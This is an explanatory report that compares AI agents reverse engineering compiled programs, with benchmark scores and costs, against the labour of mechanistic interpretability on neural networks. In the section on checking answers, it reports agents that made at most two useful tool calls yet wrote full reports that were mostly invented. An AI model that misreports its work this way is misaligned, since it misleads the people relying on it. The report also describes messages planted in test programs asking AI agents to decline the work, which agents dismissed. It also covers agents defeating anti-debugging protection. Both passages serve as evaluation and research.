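| Program | What the agent must do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | Write a client that gets through every stage of an encrypted exchange | 4.84 | 4.88 | 3.05 |
| File format | Write a decoder for a compressor's archives | 6.00 | 4.16 | 3.08 |
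| Game | Find and trigger six hidden behaviours | none graded | 3.57 | 2.69 |
| Malware | Write a tool that undoes an infection without harming the user's files | 5.72 | 2.06 | 0.19 |
| Firmware (six binaries only) | Take control of a locked device | none graded | 6.00 | 1.67 |

Games were hardest for GPT-6 Astra in the internal runs. It solved the C version in 91% of attempts but the Rust version in only 36%. The hidden behaviours never occur in normal play, and some depend on information spread over several parts of the game, so finding one piece of suspicious code isn't enough.

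GPT-5.5 fully solved 10 of the 262 binaries, although the closely related GPT-5.5 Pro had matched the top ten people on programs of about 450 lines. The models, tools and tasks differ, so program length can't be the whole explanation. Spence and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by giving agents the same task on a small compression program of about 1,100 lines. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all eight versions, each taking 4.5 minutes and costing $0.90. On the full-size compressor it solved seven of eight, taking 95 minutes and costing $31.45.

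The full-size compressor has 12,000 to 21,000 lines, depending on the language. It is 11 to 19 times as long as the small one, but it took 21 times as long to solve and cost 35 times as much. It is also more intricate, with several compression methods and an error-correcting layer stacked together, so the comparison can't separate the effects of length and intricacy.

Familiar code was cheap to analyse, whatever its origin. Spence and colleagues also changed about 200 lines of a well-known public compressor, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved every version in about ten minutes for $2.19. An agent that recognises a program can skip most of the analysis, as the engineer who recognised Blowfish did.

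Removing names lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50 to 71% and those of three stronger models by 10 to 15%, but did not lower GPT-6 Astra's score. Compiler optimisation hardly affected the four strongest models.

Costs vary widely around the average. In a set of runs that Vals AI plotted, the cost per binary ranged from under $7 to $137. An agent solved one unprotected compressor for $34 when the binary still had its names and for $137 when it didn't. Many of the most expensive runs were on protected programs that the agent never solved.

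At the rate experts worked on small programs, 17,000 lines would take them 43 hours, over a hundred times as long as GPT-6 Astra's 18 minutes. The 43 hours is an extrapolation, however, because Spence and colleagues don't report any times for people on these programs, and the tasks don't require anyone to understand every line. The programs are also small compared with commercial ones, which commonly have hundreds of thousands of lines.

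None of the tasks requires the agent to produce the source code of a whole program. The file-format tasks come closest, because the agent has to write a decoder that recovers every byte. Spence and colleagues also describe ProgramBench, a 2026 benchmark in which agents get the binary and documentation of a well-known open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and have to rebuild its behaviour. They may not use a decompiler, so they work mostly from what the program does. Most research on decompiling with language models has been less ambitious. According to *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026), the usual method still produces the code in a single pass, with no chance to find and correct errors. None of this work gives a cost for a complete reconstruction like those volunteers made of the Zelda games.

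### What protection costs an agent

Spence and colleagues built their own protection system, partly to keep agents from recognising a published one. It keeps the program encrypted and decrypts it in small pieces. An ordinary protected program checks for a debugger and quits if it finds one, but an attacker can delete that check. In this system, the program uses the result of the check to calculate its decryption key. If a debugger is present, the key is wrong and the program breaks later, with no sign of the cause.

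The effect of protection depended almost entirely on the model. On otherwise identical builds, protection cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50, Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32, and GPT-6 Astra's by 0.10. The cost per solved task rose for all of them.

| Model | Unprotected, per task solved | Protected, per task solved | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $2.15 | $3.18 | 1.5 times |
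| GPT-5.6 Sol | $6.52 | $22.39 | 3.4 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $7.22 | $66.98 | 9.3 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $6.93 | $105.79 | 15.3 times |

A protection that multiplied the cost of an attack by 15 with one model multiplied it by only 1.5 with another model from the same year, though the weaker models' figures are unstable because they solved so few protected tasks. A company can't assume that a protection will stay strong for long. Until recently, machine learning research had hardly addressed the removal of code protection. None of the 246 papers in the survey *SoK* had it as the main subject.

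Spence and colleagues also tried adding messages to the programs to ask AI agents to decline the work. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed them in one reasoning step, and in one configuration the message helped an agent find the protected code.

### Who checks the answer?

In the internal runs, GPT-6 Astra made four attempts at each of the 262 binaries. All four attempts were fully correct for 191 binaries, and none were for 2. For the other 69, some attempts were fully correct and some were not. The benchmark's grader was used to identify the correct ones, but an analyst with an unknown binary has no grader. Spence and colleagues did not test whether the agent could identify its own correct answers, which they call an open question.

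Some answers are easy to check. A decoder probably works if it turns an archive into a readable document, and a client can be tested against a server, which will accept or reject its messages. A tool that cleans up malware is harder to check, since it could leave something behind or damage a file without anyone noticing.

Written explanations may be the hardest to check, because a false one can look complete. In Doria and colleagues' trial, 17 attempts scored zero. In 12 of them, the agent made no more than two useful tool calls but still wrote a full report, most of it invented. Only open-weight models did this, and anyone checking a log of the agent's tool calls would have noticed. A wrong claim from an agent that had read the code would be harder to catch.

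A rough way to put the labour is

H = c + e × T

where H is the human time per program, c is the time to check a report, e is the share of reports that the check rejects, and T is the time to do the work by hand. This assumes that the check catches every error and that a person redoes each rejected job from scratch. If the work takes an hour by hand and one report in eight is wrong, the agent saves time only when a check takes less than 52.5 minutes. That sounds easy to achieve, but a careful checker may have to read much of the same code.

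There is very little data on c. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) describes a person interpreting the output to work out what a program is for, but doesn't report how long that step took. The three people in Basque and colleagues' experiment who pursued a flaw that didn't exist give some idea of how much work a wrong answer can cause, but they weren't checking a finished report.

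*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) comes closest to a timed test. Four people with different levels of experience spent ten minutes labelling functions by hand and ten minutes checking labels proposed by a language model. Four people are too few to settle much, and the functions came from applications built on language models, with source code available. The same design would work for binaries if analysts checked agents' reports on programs whose workings the researchers already knew.

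## Does experience with binaries carry over to neural networks?

Some experience with binaries carries over to neural networks. A network's weights completely describe what it does, as a binary does for a program, and each main kind of binary tool has a rough counterpart for networks. But the counterparts seldom automate the same step, and a trained network has no original source code to check an explanation against. Hours measured on binaries therefore don't convert directly into hours for networks.

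### What the comparison predicts about labour

*Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", credits the field's first explicit definition to Elhage and colleagues (2021), who compared the work to a programmer turning "complicated binaries into human-readable source code". Olah's 2022 note matched parts of compiled programs to parts of neural networks in detail, and each match implies something about how analysts should spend their time.

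| In a program | In a network | What this implies about labour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine code | Weights | Reading them is a finite job, and the result holds for every input |
| Processor | Architecture | People learn it once and reuse the knowledge on every model of that design |
| Contents of memory | Activations | Watching a run can settle questions that are slow to settle by reading |
| Variables | Features | Much of the work lies in finding out what the values stand for |

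The prediction about the architecture holds up well, and the architecture is easier to understand for networks than for binaries. A PC processor has hundreds of instructions, while a language model repeats a few kinds of layer.

The prediction about weights is so far mostly a hope. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a language model only a network's weights, written as text, and describes this as closer to reading a program than to observing a computation. The established methods it reviews need the network's internal activity, so researchers usually have to run the network. Using these methods is like using a debugger, and what researchers learn from a set of runs may not hold for other inputs.

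Olah's argument depends mostly on features. A reader can't understand a line such as `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` are. Olah thinks a program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but calls the idea of a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables "terrifying". Once researchers have good features, they should be able to read each weight separately, as a link between two features.

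Ameisen and colleagues could partly test this, because their method also measures how strongly features are connected regardless of the prompt. They made sense of the connections for adding small numbers, where a feature for answers ending in 5 receives input from features for sums such as 6 + 9, but found most others hard to understand. One reason is interference, in which features that share neurons have connections that play no useful part in the computation. Finding the variables therefore probably doesn't finish the most laborious part of the work.

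### Where networks are harder

The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that a network goes straight from a training objective to weights, without the design document and source code that come before a binary. Reverse engineers rely heavily on those steps. The engineer who saw a count from 0 to 51 and thought of a deck of cards was guessing why a programmer would use that number. Training doesn't have to produce parts that a person would have thought of. Sharkey and colleagues argue that models and people can solve the same problem differently, citing a finding that a model 1% the size of GPT-3 predicts the next piece of text better than people do.

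The missing source code also rules out one way of building tools for understanding neural networks. *Decaf* (2026) explains that neural decompilers suit their task because developers can compile existing source code and train on the resulting pairs of source and compiled code. Developers can't train a "network decompiler" this way because nobody has a large set of capable networks paired with readable versions of them.

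A binary's functions are normally separate, so an analyst can skip the irrelevant ones. A network has layers, many of which contain attention heads, units that move information from one word to another. These divisions come from the architecture and needn't match the jobs the network does. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small language model into simpler pieces and found that pieces with one recognisable role in an attention layer typically spanned several heads. When nobody has marked the boundaries between parts, it is hard to lower s, the share a person has to read in the rough model for binaries.

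Superposition is a further difficulty. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which Olah compares to a program with a strange memory layout. Programs usually give each byte one meaning, partly because processors handle bytes efficiently. Some networks align features with neurons for a similar reason, but many neurons still respond to several features. Obfuscators that merge several variables into one create a similar mixture on purpose. In one small experiment this slowed participants down, which suggests that code with mixed storage takes longer to understand even when the rest of it is readable.

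The most serious difference may be that a network has no source to check an explanation against. Contestants in perfect decompilation could compile their attempt and compare it with the target byte for byte. An explanation of a network can match its behaviour perfectly on known inputs and still be worthless. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an "explanation" with one component for each training input, which produces the right output for that input and is ignored on all others. This lookup table reproduces every answer in the training data, but someone could build it without looking inside the network.

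### Where networks are easier

Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages of studying artificial networks over studying brains. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise. They can see the strength of every connection, remove any neuron, and work on the same model as their colleagues. Olah's collaborators all knew, for instance, that the unit labelled 4c:447 in the image recogniser InceptionV1 was a car detector, and could build on that knowledge. Most of these are not advantages over binaries, because a reverse engineer with a debugger and a copy of the program already has them.

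Networks have the advantage of tolerating small changes, whereas altering one instruction can easily crash a program. A researcher can strengthen a feature slightly, rerun the network and see how much the output changes, and the computer can repeat this automatically for thousands of features.

Gradients are another gain. A gradient gives the rate at which one value in the network changes as another changes. Ameisen and colleagues use gradients to calculate the connections in an attribution graph. The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

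A = a × w

where a is how active s is on this prompt and w is the rate at which the input to t changes with a. If a is 3 and w is 0.5, s contributes 1.5 to t. A single backward pass, which works from the target towards the input, provides what is needed to calculate the contributions of all the earlier features. An analyst tracing a value through a binary has no equally general shortcut, because a program full of yes-or-no branches has no useful gradient. The shortcut has a price, however. To keep the effects linear, Ameisen and colleagues hold fixed the network's choices about which words to attend to, and on some prompts those choices are the whole story. When the model completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text but not that the model looked there because "Aunt" preceded it.

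Training data can help too, if researchers have it. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their model on the Pile, a public collection of text, and could look up passages that activate a given part of the network. For many commercial models, only the developer can look up training passages this way.

A person can ask a language model what it is doing, which isn't possible with an ordinary binary. The answer takes almost no work to get and may suggest where to look, but it doesn't prove what the model is doing. Sharkey and colleagues warn that humanlike text tempts people to assume a humanlike process produced it.

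### The tools compared

| Binary tool | Nearest counterpart | Does it remove the same step? |
|---|---|---|
| Decompiler | SAE | Mostly not: it proposes variables but doesn't rebuild the operations on them |
| Library signatures | Features shared across models | Partly: it saves naming, but not working out how a model uses the feature |
| Comparison of versions | Comparison of models | Partly: it finds some changes, but can't clear the rest of the network |
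| Debugger | Activation patching | Partly: it tests what a part does, but the values have no ready meaning |
| Learned variable names | Automatic feature labels | Yes, and they can mislead in the same way |
| Symbolic execution | Inputs optimised by gradient | Partly: it finds an example, but can't prove that none exists |

**Decompilers and SAEs.** Olah says a reverse engineer must split memory into variables and work out what each one means. In a binary, the split is often obvious, so an SAE mainly does a step that takes binary analysts relatively little work. A decompiler mainly combines instructions into expressions and loops. The attribution graph is a closer match for that, though it covers one prompt at a time.

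A decompiler also gives the same output each time it runs on the same binary, but SAEs trained on the same model can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random numbers from which training started. Each SAE had about 131,000 features, and only 30% of the features were shared between them. Someone who had labelled the features of one SAE would have to redo much of the work for another. The practical loss may be smaller than this suggests, because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear across training runs carry most of the information relevant to the model's predictions.

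The method from Bushnaq and colleagues is closer in spirit to a decompiler because it splits the weights themselves. It writes each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one direction in the incoming activity (V) and writes to one direction in the outgoing activity (U). Training favours pieces such that only a few matter for any given input, and it tests whether the others can be removed in any combination without changing the output. Bushnaq and colleagues then edited one piece by hand, which changed the model's predictions of emoticons.

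Their model had only 67 million parameters, and they traced just small parts of a few behaviours by hand. A deliberate search could also find supposedly irrelevant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions, the discrepancy was 0.83 after about 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. They don't know how robust the pieces must be before explanations of single prompts can be safely combined into an explanation of the whole model.

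**Signatures and shared features.** In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one set of features for four language models from different developers, each with around a billion parameters. The shared features preserved 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activity as four separate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did. The team could then attach a new model without changing the features or their labels.

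This could save a lot of repeated labelling, but the match is looser than with a library function, which does the same thing in both programs when its signature matches correctly. In the shared set, scores for how well labels described when features were active correlated at about 0.9 between models, but scores for the features' effects on output correlated at only 0.48. A researcher could reuse the name but would still have to trace what the new model does with the feature. Only about 11% of the label and model combinations passed the researchers' threshold for clarity, similar to the rates for separate SAEs.

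**Comparing versions.** Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, draw a parallel with software, where developers review what changed instead of rereading all the code. They trained a relative of the SAE on two models at once, reserving some features for each model alone. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with the Chinese model Qwen3 8B without specifying political topics in advance. They found a feature in Qwen that controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Turning the Qwen feature up switched on censorship of topics sensitive in China, and turning it down switched the censorship off. Turning up the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, but turning it down had no interpretable effect.

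In tests with artificial data, reserving features in this way found more of the real differences but usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider that a good tradeoff for safety work, though somebody has to spend time dismissing each false alarm. Missed changes are harder to deal with. An analyst comparing two versions of a binary can usually ignore any function that is identical in both, but further training can shift many of a network's weights slightly, leaving no unchanged region to ignore. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow topic leaves visible signs. But *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing methods of the kind Jiralerspong and Bricken used aren't sensitive enough to recover subtle changes from such training.

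In activation patching, a researcher replaces one internal value during a run, often with the value from a run on a different prompt, and checks whether the output changes. Like a debugger, this can test a guess about what a part is for, but it is less helpful for forming the guess. An analyst who pauses a program and sees that `fuel` is 0 can interpret the value from its name, but a researcher who sees an activation of 0.37 can't interpret it until someone has worked out what it represents. The result can also differ depending on whether the replacement is zero, an average or a value from another prompt.

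Researchers commonly use a language model to label a neural network's features from text that activates them. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested such labels on Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Features failed to activate on text with their labelled meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in English, and more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script. The labels did not indicate these failures. DIRTY's confident but wrong variable names caused similar trouble for people reading decompiled code, though those readers could at least check the names against the code on the screen.

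### A processor whose design was known

Nobody can look up the right explanation of a trained network, so it is useful to test research methods on a system that people do understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested methods from neuroscience on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor found in the Apple I. Another team had reconstructed the processor from microscope images, down to its 3,510 transistors. The simulated chip started up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor and wire, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

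They first disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 had no effect. A further 186 each stopped only one game when disabled, so a researcher who didn't know the design might claim to have found a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition and aren't specific to any game.

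Other methods gave similarly promising results. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five that Jonas and Kording gave as examples had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test of which regions influence which correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Compressing all the activity into six patterns revealed the chip's clock and its memory read/write signal. None of these results led to the account that engineering students learn, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

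The experiment shows that full recordings and the freedom to alter any part, two of the advantages of networks, aren't enough to understand a system. It also shows that a method can produce orderly, plausible results that are misleading. Jonas and Kording could recognise that their results were misleading only because they knew the design.

Jonas and Kording's experiment doesn't show that the chip, or a network, is impossible to understand. They blame the methods. They observed whole games starting up, and say that disabling transistors would have revealed more if they had controlled exactly which code was running. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped. Interpretability researchers can choose a prompt that isolates one behaviour, such as completing an acronym. They also have newer methods, which Jonas and Kording did not test.

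The experiment also fits Olah's comparison awkwardly. Olah compares the processor to the network's architecture, which researchers already know. *Donkey Kong* differs from *Pitfall* because of the program in memory, but Jonas and Kording were looking for the difference in the chip.

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) addresses the same question for trained networks, where there is no known correct answer to check the results against. It notes that developers of a method normally try it first on artificial data with known properties. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this for SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They mixed 3,200 known features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data,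 which would normally count as a good result. However, three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were the most common ones, which is a weakness in a tool meant to find rare and dangerous behaviour.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary SAEs on real language models with versions that had some parts fixed at or near random values. The restricted versions scored about as well, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features were and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits. The near-random version could still learn to some extent, because each feature's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees during training. The result therefore casts more doubt on the usual scores than on SAEs themselves.

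Sharkey and colleagues discuss another way to check explanations, using model organisms, which are networks that researchers have deliberately given a known property. Researchers can then check explanations of that property, but not of anything else the network learned.

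## What does it take to explain part of a network?

Researchers have explained small parts of trained networks in great detail, but they have rarely recorded how long it took. The most useful published figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2025 its researchers needed a few hours to understand how a model handled one short prompt, and their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Since 2023 researchers have used language models for some of the steps, above all to label features, which can cost less than a cent per feature. But labels and explanations can look convincing even when they are wrong, and checking them takes time.

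### A neuron that responds to curves

The early studies relied on manual work. The image recogniser InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, and the online journal Distill presented this as a number that a group could tackle. *Zoom In*, an essay in the same journal, raised the idea of spending thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. Five thousand hours would have allowed about half an hour per neuron.

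*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) examined ten neurons in one layer that each seemed to respond to curves at a particular angle. Images generated by computer to make these neurons respond as strongly as possible always showed curves, but such images only show what a neuron does at its most active. To see how one of the ten behaved more generally, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 ordinary images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve, without seeing how the neuron had responded. At ten seconds an image, which is only a guess, the sorting would have taken over two hours.

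When the neuron responded strongly, the image reliably contained a curve. The neuron also responded to many images that Cammarata had not classed as curves, and a closer look showed that many of these contained faint curves. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had started to see afterimages and found it hard to tell a faint curve from an illusion. The team also tested the neuron on computer-drawn curves, whose angle and radius they could set exactly.

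*Curve Circuits* (2021), a follow-up by the same group, describes a more demanding test. The researchers worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then built an artificial version by setting its weights by hand. Its neurons responded to drawn curves roughly as the originals did. This resembles what the contestants in perfect decompilation did, although the match was approximate and covered one small part of the network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs revealed curve detectors that this unusually thorough work had missed, and that nobody could have seen by looking at neurons one at a time.

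### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a much simpler target, small networks that they trained to add numbers the way hours add on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. They report fully reverse engineering the method these networks learned, which turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

On a 12-hour clock, 9 corresponds to 270 degrees and 5 to 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network represents the angles by their sines and cosines, which it can combine using an identity from school trigonometry:

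cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Each possible answer then gets a score, the cosine of the difference between its own angle and the total. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours on the clock still score 0.87, so a small error could make a wrong answer score highest. Using several clock hands that turn at different speeds widens the gap. If one hand moves 30 degrees per hour and another moves 150, and the network adds their scores, the right answer gets 2 and no wrong answer gets more than 1. The networks in this study used between three and eight speeds, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

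Nanda and colleagues confirmed the explanation by analysing the weights and activations and by removing chosen frequencies, which correspond to the clock hands. Few explanations of networks are this complete, but even this one doesn't automatically apply to the next network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* also cites a finding that changing the training settings can lead a network to solve the same problem in a qualitatively different way. Three years after the original study, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still examines exactly how two-layer networks use these angles and why training produces them.

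### How GPT-2 picks the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied a behaviour of GPT-2 small, an early but real language model. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The strength of this preference, measured as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, averaged 3.56.

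They then worked backwards from the answer through the model's 144 attention heads. For each head, they ran the model on an ordinary sentence but replaced the signal going directly from that head to the output. They took the replacement from a similar sentence with three unrelated names, which has no right answer. If the head matters, the gap should change. They call this method path patching. After finding the important heads, they tested what each one did and repeated the search one step further back.

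| Question | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which heads write the answer? | Patch each head's direct path to the output | Three heads push towards "Mary", and two push the other way |
| What do the three heads do? | Measure which words they attend to, and what they would output for other names | They attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to |
| Why "Mary" and not "John"? | Patch the paths that steer the three heads' attention | Four earlier heads steer it away from "John" |
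| Where do those four get their information? | Patch the paths into them | From heads that detect a repeated word and pass on its position |
| Is anything missing? | Switch off all three copying heads | The gap shrinks by only 5%, because other heads take over |

The last result surprised the researchers. Eight backup heads, some of which had behaved quite differently before, compensated for the removed ones. A researcher who tests a part by removing it may therefore wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

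The finished circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of all the other heads with averages, the circuit still produced 87% of the original gap. But a smaller circuit without the backup heads came even closer to the full model, so a good score here doesn't show that an explanation is complete. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer, and a researcher has found only one. That route alone reproduces the behaviour. If the researcher switches it off in both the model and the circuit, however, the model still works and the circuit has nothing left. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared

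F(C without K) and F(M without K)

where F is the average gap, C is the circuit, M is the whole model and K is any set of heads in the circuit. If the circuit is complete, the two values should be close for every K. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million possible subsets, far too many to test. Random sets gave similar values, but a deliberate search found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original gap.

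The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" should cause errors by repeating the other name too. Such sentences raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John, the name already repeated, lowered it slightly. One of the researchers found these examples after thinking about the problem for an hour. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found them without knowing the circuit.

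They also list what they left unexplained. They did not study the layers that process each word separately, though switching off all but the first of these layers makes the model fail at the task. They skipped several checks on the heads that detect repetition because they ran out of time.

Figures like that hour are rare because the people who explained circuits by hand seldom logged their time. Studies of reverse engineers, by contrast, timed participants to the minute. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, say only that explaining circuits by hand typically took substantial time and several researchers. A total would also be hard to interpret. For Wang and colleagues, it would include the time spent inventing path patching, which anyone explaining a similar circuit today can use.

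### Attribution graphs, step by step

In a manual study, researchers usually need a guess about how the model works before they can test anything. Attribution graphs, the diagrams used in the acronym example, are meant to supply that guess, and each graph takes seven steps to make.

1. Researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates part of the model's computation using features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's transcoder had 30 million features.
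2. They run the model on one prompt and record which features are active. Wherever the transcoder's copy is inexact, they add an "error node", which nobody can interpret.
3. A computer calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections.
4. An algorithm removes the parts with little influence on the answer, usually about nine nodes in ten.
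5. A person labels the remaining features by reading passages of text that activate them.
6. The person groups features that do the same job in this prompt.
7. The person strengthens or weakens a group in the original model and checks whether the rest changes as the graph implies.

Training the transcoder takes mostly machine time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for a model with 9 billion parameters and a larger set of features. The last three steps take people's time for every new prompt.

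Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Weakening the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland made it answer "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

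How much a person has to read depends on the pruning in step 4. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one acronym prompt. The completeness score roughly measures what share of the influence on the important nodes the graph accounts for.

| Nodes left to read | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 236 nodes to 27 cuts the reading by almost 90% but loses a third of the completeness.

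Ameisen and colleagues call the grouping in step 6 labour-intensive. They tried to automate it, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. One reason is that the features are often too specific. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Someone has to recognise that several narrow features amount to the same thing, and do it again when the next prompt activates a different set.

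Labelling also went wrong more often than a reader would guess from the tidy diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes in labelling the features for addition when they relied on sample passages. For example, they thought one feature responded to any sum ending in 5, but it responded only to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They could correct this because they could test every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, so mistakes about the features for harmful requests are harder to catch.

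### A few hours for one short prompt

Lindsey and colleagues report that, once the graph exists, a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that picture can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the work at "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. These figures are the researchers' impressions of their own work, not timed records, and they exclude the time spent building the tools and learning to use them.

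Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so each explained prompt also took about three failed attempts. If every attempt took two hours, each explained prompt would take eight hours of work. If the researchers gave up on the failed attempts after half an hour, it would take three and a half. Nobody has published how long the failures took. Even the successful explanations captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

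The method's main benefit may be that it reveals things nobody would have thought to test. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word, but they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the end of the first line. When they weakened the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They saw signs of such planning in about half the poems they examined. Activation patching could have tested for this planning, but only if someone had already thought of the idea.

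A graph's predictions also become less reliable across more layers, because errors build up from one layer to the next. For pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence the graph showed and the effect of switching off the earlier feature, but predictions about features many layers later were much worse. A person who checks only the final answer could miss a mistake in an intermediate step.

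### Finding the parts automatically

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated part of the work that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. Their procedure patches one connection after another, keeps those that affect the behaviour and discards the rest. Each test requires another run of the model, so the search takes a lot of computation when there are many connections. Later methods use gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once, with some loss of accuracy.

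These methods produce a list of parts and connections but, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, don't address what the parts mean. In the table on GPT-2, the search would automate most of the work in the first, third and fourth rows, but somebody would still have to discover that the three final heads copy names.

Someone also has to choose the behaviour and write suitable sentences, which is harder than it sounds. Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of heads outside their circuit with averages. Averages over ordinary sentences would still have carried the information that one name was repeated, making the heads that detect repetition seem less important, so they used sentences with three different names. Ameisen and colleagues cite a later finding that seemingly minor choices of this kind can strongly affect how faithful a circuit appears. An automatic search applies such a choice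 thousands of times without checking whether it is suitable.

### Labels for less than a cent

Labelling features is the step where machines have greatly reduced human labour. In 2023 Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons by showing it passages of text and how strongly the neuron responded to each word. A language model then used each description to predict the neuron's responses to other text, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real responses.

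In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. The cost per feature fell from roughly 13 cents to between 0.1 and 0.6 cents. A person who spent a minute on each feature would need 25,000 hours.

Most of the saving came from cheaper checking. EleutherAI gives these prices per million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

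| Step | What the model has to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the label | Describe what the example passages have in common | $3,400 |
| Scoring by simulation (the 2023 method) | Predict the response to every word | $96,000 |
| Scoring by detection or fuzzing | Answer yes or no about whole passages or marked words | $2,540 |

In detection, the model is given a label and several passages and has to pick out those that activate the feature. In fuzzing, every passage has some words marked, and the model has to determine whether they are the words that activated the feature. Together, the two scores correlated at 0.61 with the older simulation score.

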